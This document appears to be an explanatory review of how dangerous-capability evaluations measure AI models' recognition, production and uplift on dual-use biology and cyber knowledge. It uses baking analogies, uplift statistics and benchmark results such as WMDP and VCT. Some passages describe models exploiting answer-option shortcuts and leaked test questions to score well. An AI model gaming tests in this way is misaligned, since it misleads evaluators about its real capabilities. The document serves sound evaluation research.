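# Recognition and production of dual-use knowledge in AI models, and what each says about uplift

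## Recognizing an answer, producing a result, and helping a person

Dangerous-capability testing measures what an AI model could contribute to large-scale harm, usually before its developer releases it. Most of it concerns biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, which all draw on dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge that serves legitimate work and could also serve serious harm. Security engineers look for the same software flaws as intruders, and much of what vaccine researchers know about viruses would be useful to someone who wanted to cause harm. Testers check whether a model has such knowledge, but good textbooks contain it too, so they also test what the model can do with it and whether a person would get further by using the model.

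Developers test models because the results affect how they release them. Several have published capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability or that it lacks one, but in 2025 some developers could show neither. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little or no training in the field develop biological weapons. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 gave no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but the company could not rule that out.

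Governments have begun to require such testing. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) lists the EU AI Act, which mandates evaluations of frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which require developers to report safety evaluations publicly.

Testers rarely measure the harmful act itself, because asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical and could break the law or an international treaty. Instead, they often use benign proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures that require similar skills. They also try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, so some tests use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training.

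### Four terms and a loaf of bread

Suppose someone wants to know how good a model is at baking.

*Recognition* is picking out or confirming a correct answer that the model has been given. For example, the model picks "leave the dough to rise" from four options for the step after kneading.

*Production* means supplying an answer, plan, design or program without being shown a correct option. For example, a model writing a whole bread recipe has to think of letting the dough rise without a reminder.

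A *working artifact* is a product that passes a test of function. One test of a model's bread recipe is whether a bread machine that follows it exactly produces an edible loaf. An experienced baker would be less suitable than the machine for this test, because the baker would notice a missing ingredient and add it. In cybersecurity, the equivalent of the edible loaf is a program that runs.

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they would have. To measure it, a study could have some beginners bake with the model's help and others with cookbooks and the internet, then compare how many good loaves each group makes. Unlike the test with the bread machine, this one also depends on what the beginners know and do. A beginner may ask the wrong question, misread a correct answer, or not know what properly kneaded dough feels like.

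The recognition-production gap is the difference between how well a model recognizes correct answers and how well it produces working results on the same topic. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) study a closely related gap, which they call the generation-verification gap. Their example is a model that does better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" They distinguish such factual gaps from computational ones, where checking a solution takes less work than finding it, and from aesthetic ones, where a reader can see that a page is brilliant without being able to write it. A recipe involves at least the factual and computational gaps, because the baker has to recall facts and combine them into a coherent procedure.

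"Uplift" is the least settled of these words. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, count any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI institute relates the word to what bad actors could do, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge-based uplift, such as a better written plan, from "real uplift," which is an increase in a person's practical laboratory skill.

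### The ladder of test formats

The tests in use run from a tick in a box to a trial with human participants.

| Format | What the test-taker supplies | What counts as success | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | One pick from a short list | The pick matches the key | Recognition |
| Choice of all correct statements | A verdict on every statement | Every verdict is right | Recognition |
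| Short written answer | A few words or a number | The answer agrees with the key | Production |
| Long written protocol | A full procedure, in order | A grader finds the necessary steps in the text | Production |
| Agentic task | Many steps of work with tools | The end result passes a check | Usually a working artifact |
| Trial with people | A person's own attempt, with or without the model | The person completes the task | Uplift |

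The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy of biological tests. Evaluations of hazardous knowledge test whether a model can supply the information needed for a step, while evaluations of "automated processes" test whether it can carry out the step independently. The Forum puts controlled studies with people in a separate category because they measure how the model affects people's abilities.

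A format lower in the table is not always harder than the one above it. Blind guessing scores 25% on a four-option question, but only about 3% on a set of five true-or-false statements, which has 32 possible patterns of answers. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point to a virology test that exists in several formats, on which models did worse at selecting all the correct statements than at writing an open answer. A model can therefore score higher on production than on recognition of the same material because the marking is more forgiving. Part of any difference between two formats comes from the scoring rules, so comparing raw percentages across formats can mislead in either direction.

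Developers have relied heavily on question-and-answer tests. Ho and Berg reviewed the documents that developers publish with new models and found that closed questions with automatic grading made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's as of June 2025. Such tests are also common outside safety work. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and found that 40% used multiple choice at least in part, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

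Time is the main obstacle to testing each new model in a laboratory trial. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, describes a trial during which four new frontier models came out. A company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. Money is a smaller obstacle, since METR puts the cost of that trial at $1.9 million, between its figures for two leading biology benchmarks. But once a benchmark is built, it can be run on the next model in an afternoon, while repeating a trial means bringing participants back to the laboratory.

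### Measuring uplift

Let p₁ be the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed without it. Three measures of uplift are in common use:

- difference in success rates = p₁ − p₀
- risk ratio = p₁ / p₀
- odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

"Risk" is a term from medicine and here means the probability of success. Odds compare successes with failures, so 90 good loaves out of 100 give odds of 9 to 1. In an invented trial, beginners attempt an easy loaf and a difficult one, with 100 people in each group.

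| | Easy loaf | Difficult loaf |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed without the model | 60 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Succeed with the model | 90 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Difference | 30 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | 1.5 | 3 |
| Odds ratio | 6 | 3.1 |

All three figures are correct, but the difference and the odds ratio show the model helping more with the easy loaf, while the risk ratio shows it helping more with the difficult one. For someone worried about rare but terrible outcomes, the difficult loaf's tripling from 2% to 6% may matter more than the larger percentage-point increase for the easy loaf. A reader needs p₀ to see which situation a ratio describes.

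The odds ratio is the easiest to misread. Someone who takes the 6 to mean "six times as likely to succeed" is off by a factor of four. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, warns that this mistake is common in published studies and always exaggerates the effect. The error is small when the event is rare. In a Cochrane teaching example, 5 headaches among 65 people are a risk of 0.077 and odds of 0.083, which are nearly the same. When 130 people out of 165 are still awake, the risk is 0.79 and the odds are 3.71.

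The risk ratio cannot exceed 1/p₀, so when a quarter of people succeed unaided, the largest possible ratio is 4. Ho and Berg noticed that the published description of an Anthropic trial combined a baseline score of 25% with a fivefold threshold for concern, which would require a score of 125% unless the scoring scale went above 100. If nobody succeeds without the model, calculating the ratio means dividing by zero. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) favors the ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift and would treat this case as infinite and as a flag for the highest scrutiny, because the model has made an incapable person capable. That works if the true baseline is zero, but a trial shows only the observed baseline. If everyone in a control group of ten fails, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to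 about 26%.

Statisticians often handle the zero by adding one half to every cell of the results table. If 0 of 100 people succeed in one group and 5 of 100 in the other, the risk ratio becomes 11. With ten times as many people in each group and the same success rates, it becomes 101. The difference in success rates is 5 percentage points in both cases, which is a good reason to always report it.

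When groups are small, one person's result can change every measure substantially. In the pilot study by Romero-Severson and colleagues, one of five people with only the internet succeeded on the first attempt, compared with three of five who also had a model. The difference is 40 percentage points, the risk ratio is 3 and the odds ratio is 6. One more success in the internet-only group would have halved the risk ratio.

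Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the model alone, a condition that two-group trials leave out. Without it, researchers can't tell whether the people and the model achieved something together or the people only passed along the model's finished work. According to the template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a well-scoped claim of uplift specifies the population, task, kind of AI access, comparison and period, and gives the size of the effect with its uncertainty.

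### From a test score to a risk

Someone who reads a high multiple-choice score as a sign of danger is relying on four premises, usually without stating them:

1. A high score shows knowledge.
2. What a model can recognize, it can produce.
3. What a model can write will work.
4. What works for the model will work for a person using it.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. The wording of the correct option may reveal that it is correct. A model may pick the right step every time and still leave it out of its own recipe. The recipe may read well but produce a dense loaf, or it may be perfect but fail for a beginner who stops kneading too soon. Even fairly dependable premises can make a weak argument when combined. If each of the four held four times in five, given the ones before it, all four would hold about two times in five.

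There is some evidence that a model can score well on expert questions without measurably helping novices do laboratory work. METR recounts that in early 2025 an OpenAI model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and that a trial with 153 novices that summer found no significant effect of AI access on completing the core laboratory tasks. Both results concern models that are now well over a year old, so they are better evidence about whether high scores imply practical help than about what current models can do.

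Even when the chain is broken, a model could provide uplift by other routes. For example, a model that is good only at recognition could tell a beginner which of three conflicting recipes from the internet is right. A model whose own recipes fail might still explain why a loaf collapsed.

Inferring safety from a *low* score relies on a different and more plausible assumption, that a model which cannot even recognize the right answers has little to offer anyone. Ho and Berg regard poor benchmark results as a good sign that a model adds minimal risk, and strong results as "highly ambiguous." According to METR, companies could use benchmarks to help rule out risk as long as models did worse than experts, but models now beat experts on most of them. Many of these benchmarks are also saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

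### What it means for one test to predict another

Whether recognition "predicts" production or uplift depends on which of three senses of "predicts" we use. The most demanding is *equal scores*, where a model that gets 80% of the baking questions right also writes recipes that work 80% of the time. Differences in guessing and marking make this unlikely even for a model that produces answers as well as it recognizes them. A looser sense is *the same ranking of models*, where the model that does better on the questions also writes recipes that work more often. The last is *a reliable warning*, where a developer can infer from a score above some line on the cheap recognition test that the model has probably crossed a threshold on the expensive test of production or uplift.

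Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% on the questions, and their recipes work 5%, 15% and 60% of the time. The question scores are much higher than the recipe success rates, but both rank the models in the same order, and a threshold of 80% on the questions would pick out the one model whose recipes usually work. Suppose two newer models then score 96% and 97% on the questions, and their recipes work 65% and 95% of the time. The rankings still match, but a one-point difference could easily be chance, so the questions would give no usable warning to a developer worried about recipes that work nine times in ten.

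Vaccaro and colleagues propose a method between equal scores and ranking, which uses a formula fitted to past trials to estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. The scores don't need to match, but the relation between benchmarks and uplift has to stay the same from older models to newer ones. That is a strong assumption when the benchmarks are saturating. They also consider the related problem of whether a harmless proxy task predicts performance on similar tasks, and suggest as an example that the proxy should account for more than a quarter of the variation in new data. A proxy could meet that standard and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

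Benchmark designers seldom check any of this. Bean and colleagues use "construct validity" to mean the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure, and predicting later performance is one part of it. Only 31.2% of the benchmark papers they reviewed included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

For safety decisions, the warning is the sense that matters most, and it can fail by missing a dangerous model or by flagging a harmless one. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a miss worse and would design studies accordingly, which seems right when the potential harm is catastrophic. But false alarms still matter. A quiz that every new model passes will never miss a dangerous one, but it can't help a developer decide which models need stronger safeguards.

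## What a correct multiple-choice answer shows

People who treat a high multiple-choice score as a sign of danger assume, first, that the score shows knowledge. Researchers can check this without a laboratory or volunteers by changing the questions and seeing how the scores change. They have done so most thoroughly for the biology part of a widely used public test. Models could answer about a third of its questions when shown only the answer options.

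### The main tests

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) to measure hazardous knowledge in models and to test methods of removing it. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the writers asked about material that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one component of it. An early version had 4,157 questions. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) gives the total as 3,668, with 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Human experts score about 60%, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

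Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Two open models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, which suggests the public questions are a fair stand-in for the sensitive ones. But both sets are multiple choice, so any weakness in the format would affect both.

LAB-Bench, published in 2024, covers everyday biology research and was not designed to measure misuse. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes the original as multiple-choice questions on searching the literature, reading figures and tables, using databases, working with DNA sequences, planning cloning experiments and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Developers use parts of it in safety testing. Ho and Berg have doubts about the protocol questions, whose writers inserted an error into a published procedure for the model to find. Real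 mistakes may look different, and someone with bad intentions could look up the correct procedure.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, measures troubleshooting. The model reads about a problem in a virology experiment, often with images, and has to select every correct statement from a list. The questions target tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing or watching and find hard to put into words, and the writers tried to choose problems that a web search would not solve. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. Novices in that study with only the internet averaged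 5.1%, though they had up to an hour and a half per question. That gap counts in the test's favor because it suggests that VCT scores depend on something people get from training in virology and can't quickly find online.

Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about biological risk than the other two benchmarks. They think many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz.

### What guessing adds

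Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among *m* options on the rest. Its expected score *p* is

p = k + (1 − k)/m

and solving for *k* gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With four options, correcting for guessing turns a score of 85% into (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 80%, because a model that knows 80 answers out of 100 will get about 5 of the other 20 by luck. The correction is larger for lower scores. The experts' 60% on WMDP becomes 47%, and a score of 40% becomes 20%. The correction never changes the order of models on a single test, but it matters when comparing tests with different numbers of options.

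The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea, which is often wrong. A model that knows none of the answers outright but can always rule out two options will score 50%, and its corrected score will still be 33%. So even a corrected score can overstate how many answers the model could give without seeing the options.

A test-taker is unlikely to get a VCT question right by guessing. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the correct ones and none of the others. A blind guesser's chance is therefore 1 in 2ⁿ for *n* statements, which ranges from 1 in 16 to 1 in 1,024.

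The drawback is that the scores understate what test-takers know, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only part of the current version, and the best of 13 open models tested in late 2026 scored 56.4%. As a rough estimate, if every question had seven statements and a test-taker were equally likely to be right about each one, independently of the others, the experts would be judging about 80% of individual statements correctly and the model about 92%.

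### Right answers without the question

Correcting a score for random guessing is easy, but correcting for options that reveal the answer is harder. For example, the question writer may have taken more care over the correct option and made it longer than the others.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured this on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%. Three language models that were shown the four options without the question scored 55%, 51% and 50%, about twice the 25% expected from blind guessing. The highest-scoring model's training data reportedly ended before WMDP was published, so it is unlikely to have simply memorized the answers.

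All three models answered 405 questions correctly, or 32% of the total. O'Brien and colleagues removed these and kept the other 868 as a more robust version of the test. A small model they had trained scored 52.8% on the full set, 73.3% on the removed questions and 43.2% on the remaining ones. Corrected for guessing, its score falls from 37% on the full set to 24% on the robust set, so about a third of its apparent knowledge disappears. Some of this drop may be because the removed questions were also easier.

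Results from another of their models are better evidence that shortcuts were involved. They filtered dual-use biology out of its training text, so it should have known little about the subject. It still scored 49% on the removed questions, compared with 35% on the others. When models trained on filtered text rated each answer separately, without seeing the other options, their scores fell to about chance.

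A correct answer from the options alone can still reflect knowledge of the subject. If the options are salt, sugar, butter and yeast, someone who bakes may suspect that the question is about what makes dough rise, and pick yeast. This takes some knowledge of baking, unlike picking the longest option. To tell these cases apart, *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It flags a shortcut only if the models choose the right option but guess the wrong question. O'Brien and colleagues didn't make this distinction, so some of their 405 questions may test knowledge of biology.

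They may also have missed some shortcuts, since they removed a question only if all three models got it right. Models can also get better at exploiting options with training. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave a small model the options from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with ten options per question, without the questions. It scored 23% at first and 41% after training on the task, compared with 10% by chance. On MMLU, the four-option test from which MMLU-Pro was developed, the trained model scored 39%, compared with 25% by chance. Corrected for guessing, the trained model's scores are 34% on MMLU-Pro and 19% on MMLU. The extra options made it harder to guess blindly but easier to use shortcuts, perhaps because a language model wrote them. Chandak and colleagues add that a model that can exploit shortcuts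 won't necessarily do so when it also sees the question.

There is less evidence about the cybersecurity questions. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports an attempt to remove cybersecurity knowledge from a small model. The correct option was the longest in 52% of the 21 WMDP questions where the removal did not hold up, and in 14% (one question) of the 7 where it did. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is the same as in biology.

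### Taking the options away

A more direct check is to give a model the same questions with and without options. Chandak and colleagues did this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and with MMLU-Pro. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options ("Which of the following...") or have several acceptable answers, so human reviewers first kept only the questions that were specific enough, which were fewer than half. A language model with the answer key then judged whether each free-form answer matched the correct one. It agreed with human graders about as well as they agreed with one another.

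On the GPQA-Diamond questions, scores fell by over 20% without the answer options, and the best model tested got 60%. Several open-weight models that had done well with the options fell in the rankings, while some small commercial chat models rose.

Two test formats can also give similar average scores but disagree on individual questions. Chandak and colleagues compared a model's free answers to math problems, which a computer could check, with its multiple-choice answers to the same problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was only 0.26, and in 85% of the mismatches the model was right with options but wrong without them. When the model had to judge each option separately, as it does on VCT, it scored about 50% overall, close to the 52% for free answers, but agreement on individual problems was still only 0.43. A test in this format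 might therefore give a good estimate of how much a model knows but a poor estimate of which topics it knows.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) replaced only the correct option with "none of the above," and most models' accuracy fell by 2 to 15 percentage points. One reasoning model chose "none of the above" on just 58% of the questions where that was the correct answer. On the rest it chose a wrong option, which suggests that it often picks the most plausible option available without having worked out the answer. These experiments, like those of Chandak and colleagues, used general questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller for current models and dual-use topics.

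### Leaked questions, wrong keys and refusals

A model may also have seen the test before. WMDP and LAB-Bench are public, and if their questions and answers end up in the training data, a model can repeat the answers without understanding the subject. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few human participants also came across full LAB-Bench questions online, along with questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test. The researchers so stopped using Humanity's Last Exam early. They kept LAB-Bench because few of its questions had turned up, and asked participants not to look at the answers.

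If a model does much better on public questions than on unpublished ones of the same kind and difficulty, a likely explanation is that the public questions leaked into its training data. The questions that Li and colleagues held back could be used for this test, but their own comparison was from early 2024 and can't rule out leaks into later models.

Errors in the answer key lower the highest score a model can earn through knowledge alone. If 8% of the keys are wrong, a model that knows everything will score 92%, and a higher score would mean that it had matched some of the mistakes. Questions with several correct statements are especially likely to have a wrong key. If experts misjudge just 1% of statements, about 7% of seven-statement questions will have one. Ho and Berg note that some VCT problems are so specialized that they approach the limits of expert consensus.

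Refusals can make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. SecureBio found that two commercial models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its other biology tests. Both did better than a newer pre-release model on the questions they answered. A tester who counts refusals as wrong answers is partly measuring the model's safety training. This is less of a problem for WMDP as Li and colleagues ran it, because they had the model write nothing and looked at which of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability of coming next.

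### How quickly the scores rose

Lennart Justen's 2025 survey, *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, tested 27 models on eight benchmarks. Ho and Berg combined its results with others in a chart, which shows that models mostly scored below the expert baselines in early 2023. By June 2025, the best models scored clearly above those baselines, and WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated.

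The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was not saturated. The highest score at the time was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3, about twice the expert average. Anthropic had called the test saturated because models had outscored the experts, which Ho and Berg considered a mistake. A test can keep distinguishing between models long after they outscore people, and 43.8% could be the highest possible score only if more than half of the answers in the key were wrong.

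By December 2025, many biology tests were "pretty much saturated," as SecureBio's Bryce Cai put it in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, four open models scored between 78% and 86% on WMDP's biology questions, and the top two were a tenth of a point apart, with a margin of error of about two points each. In chemistry, the models scored between 65% and 77%. On LAB-Bench, the best models now outscore people on the cloning questions, although Laurent and colleagues caution that the human comparison there has weaknesses. Scores on their successor test, which is mostly open-ended and more realistic in other ways, were 26% to 46% lower.

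The most recent results come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). It compares the company's new model, Beam, with 12 other open models on the text-only part of VCT and on two related SecureBio tests that use the same strict marking.

| Test | Text-only questions | Expert score | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2026 version | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
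| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | about 31% | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | about 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |

All 13 models beat the experts on the human pathogen and molecular biology tests, where the lowest model scores were 48.3% and 43.2% respectively. No score is close to 100%, so better models could still score noticeably higher. But the tests have too few questions to separate models of similar ability. The top five models on the human pathogen test scored within one percentage point of each other, which is one question out of 100, and a different set of 100 questions could easily have moved any of their scores by five points. The ranking also depends on the test. Beam came first on human pathogens, tied for third in virology and came eighth in molecular biology.

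Scores like these are hard to explain by guessing or by the length of the options, because a model has to judge every statement correctly. The best current models very probably know more than most experts about the material on these tests, at least when the task is to judge statements that someone else has written.

### Why testers keep using them

Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to grading essays, and later warned that they encourage shortcuts. Multiple-choice tests of AI models are also quick and objective to grade, and they also encourage shortcuts.

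The main advantage of multiple-choice tests for safety testing is that their results are easy to compare. Ho and Berg note that benchmarks were the only kind of biological risk evaluation whose results people could easily compare over time and across companies. Reflection AI ran all 13 models through each full test three times, with the same marking rules. Because such tests are easy to repeat, testers can also run them on every new model and notice a sudden jump in scores from one to the next.

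Grading is also hard to get wrong, because a computer only has to compare letters. Reflection AI still found that some models copied a dollar sign from the answer placeholder in the instructions into their replies, which made the grading software treat clear answers as missing. This mistake was easy to find and correct, and the company fixed it by removing the dollar sign from every model's answers. Errors are harder to spot when a language model grades free-response answers without a key, and Chandak and colleagues found that over 80% of those errors were wrong answers accepted as correct.

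The AI grader did much better with an answer key, and cost is no longer a strong argument against free answers. In a comparison of 17 models, Chandak and colleagues found that free answers with AI grading cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options. They did not test whether a model could fool the grader by answering vaguely or giving several answers at once. For now, they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a model that does well only with the AI grader will arouse suspicion.

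## Why producing an answer can be harder than recognizing one

The second premise in reasoning from a test score to a risk is that a model can produce whatever it can recognize. A simple way to test this is to ask the same exam questions with and without answer options. *From Small to Large* (2026) did this with twelve models and 2,576 medical questions, and accuracy was 31.3 percentage points lower overall without the options. Guessing alone can't explain a gap that large, because it adds at most 25 points on four-option questions, and only adds that much for a model that knows nothing. Small models lost more than large ones, so the multiple-choice scores had understated the difference between them.

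Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap between recognizing an answer and producing one. A computational gap can shrink when a model gets more attempts, and a factual gap can shrink when it gets more training on the facts. The third kind involves judgments of quality, where it is less clear that recognition is easier than production.

### Solutions that are easier to check than to find

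Suppose a host wants to seat 20 guests at a round table so that everyone sits between two friends. Checking a proposed plan means looking at 20 pairs of neighbors. Finding a plan can take much longer, because there are about 60 quadrillion ways to arrange 20 people in a circle. Clever methods can skip most of them, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every large guest list.

Mathematicians call this the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Whether such problems are harder to solve than to check is part of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed it as unsolved on November 28. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of a related algebraic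 conjecture, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a long-standing "warmup" to the main problem. Davidson and colleagues write that producing a solution is "provably harder" than checking one for many problems, but for the seating plan this is still only a widely held conjecture.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Each training example described a network and gave two orderings of its points, only one of which formed a cycle. Training raised the probability of the correct ordering relative to the incorrect one. For new pairs, the researchers counted the model as favoring whichever ordering had gained more probability during training. It favored the correct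 one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But when it had to write out a cycle itself, it never produced a correct one, even for networks it had trained on.

These results are compatible because judging depends on a ratio. The model's score for an answer *y* to a problem *x* is

r(x, y) = β · ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π₀ is the answer's probability before training, π is its probability afterwards and β is a constant. Razin and colleagues proved that a model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if its chance of writing a correct answer has grown by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If that chance starts at one in a billion and grows twentyfold, the model can be a perfect judge and still write a correct answer only once in 50 million attempts.

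The experiment shows that a model can recognize good answers almost perfectly without being able to produce any. It provides little evidence of how often this happens in the models people use, because the model tested had only about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and its training rewarded it only for telling good answers from bad ones.

### Facts that a model recognizes but can't recall

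Recalling a fact can be harder than recognizing it, even though there is no solution to search for. Someone who has forgotten a former neighbor's name can't work it out by trying harder, but may recognize it at once on an old letter. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this difference is larger for language models than for people. A model can confirm an answer by choosing between two words such as "true" and "false," but to write one it has to choose correctly from its whole vocabulary at every step.

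This is hard to study with real facts because researchers rarely know how often a model has seen them. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten differently worded sentences about each. They trained eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on the sentences. Throughout training, they asked each model to supply the answers, confirm correct ones and reject incorrect ones.

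Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. For a time, verification was well above chance while production was close to zero. The gap usually closed with more training, but in one of the smallest models it lasted until the end of training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, production collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and leveled off higher.

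In a third experiment, the researchers changed the answers and trained the models on the new ones. The models then gave the new answers, but continued to confirm the old ones as well. Production was the better guide to what the models had learned most recently, and testing only whether they confirmed the old answers would have missed the change.

The same pattern appeared in leading commercial models. Davidson and colleagues asked the models about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score half the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, an average accuracy of 84%. Correcting for guessing between two options lowers that to 68%, which reduces the gap between recognition and production from 34 points to 18. Giving the models more time to reason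 didn't close the remaining gap.

The gap between recognition and recall was smallest for events that many people had written about and for events that hardly anyone had. Models could recall and recognize recent stock prices but could do neither for old lottery numbers. A factual gap is therefore most likely between these extremes, where a model has seen something only a few times. For example, a model might recall how to make white bread but only recognize the recipe for a regional flatbread.

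In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) "pruned" a model, removing part of it so that it needed less computation to run. They then retested it on questions it had answered correctly both with and without multiple-choice options. For 12% of the English questions, 39% of the Swahili ones and 50% of the Bengali ones, the pruned model could still pick the correct answer but could no longer write it. In these cases, the beginning of the correct answer was typically still the third or fourth most likely of about 152,000 possible ways to start, so the model had not lost the answer but now ranked a few wrong ones above it.

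A further test by Wen and colleagues suggests that options don't help merely by showing what kind of answer to give. When the model had to write its answer, it was right 46.9% of the time without options, 42.2% with only wrong options, and 75.8% when the correct one was among them.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of the gap compares two averages, but the verification average depends on how many of the proposed answers are wrong. If α is the share of wrong proposals, Davidson and colleagues define a model's usefulness as a verifier as

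U = (1 − α) · P(accepts a correct answer) + α · P(rejects an incorrect answer) − max(α, 1 − α)

The last term is the score from always giving the more common verdict. With GPT 5.4's basketball figures and equal numbers of right and wrong proposals, U is 0.84 − 0.50 = 0.34. If only one proposal in ten is wrong, U falls to 0.81 − 0.90 = −0.09, although the model's knowledge is unchanged. Accepting every proposal would then work better than using the model's verdicts.

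Averages can also hide disagreement about individual answers. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each possible answer two scores. The generator score is the log-odds that the model will begin its reply with that answer, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln[p / (1 − p)]. The validator score is the log-odds that the model will reply "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the answer is correct. The paper measures the gap by the correlation between the two scores across many questions and answers. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means neither helps to predict the other.

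For example, the small model Gemma-2-2B answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but was comparatively unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal." For olives, its most likely completion was "fruit," but it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

For questions about categories like these, the correlation was 0.76 across right and wrong answers together, but 0.55 among right answers alone. The first figure is higher partly because a competent model scores right answers above wrong ones both when producing answers and when confirming them. On trivia questions, where all the answers were right, the correlation was only 0.19, so the model's confidence in confirming an answer explained about 4% of the variation in how readily it would produce one. A recognition test would have been a very poor guide to which trivia answers this model could produce, though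 larger models may be more consistent.

However, a high correlation doesn't prove ability. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained the model to make its two sets of scores agree, the correlation on trivia rose to 0.57, but correct answers typically fell from about second to about tenth in the model's ranking of possible replies.

### Judging quality

Some work has no answer key, and even recognizing the better of two attempts can be difficult. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points, so it may have been no better than chance. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time, but only after they had discussed their views and Baig and colleagues had dropped the pairs where the researchers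 were unsure or the scores were close. Before any discussion, they agreed 53% of the time.

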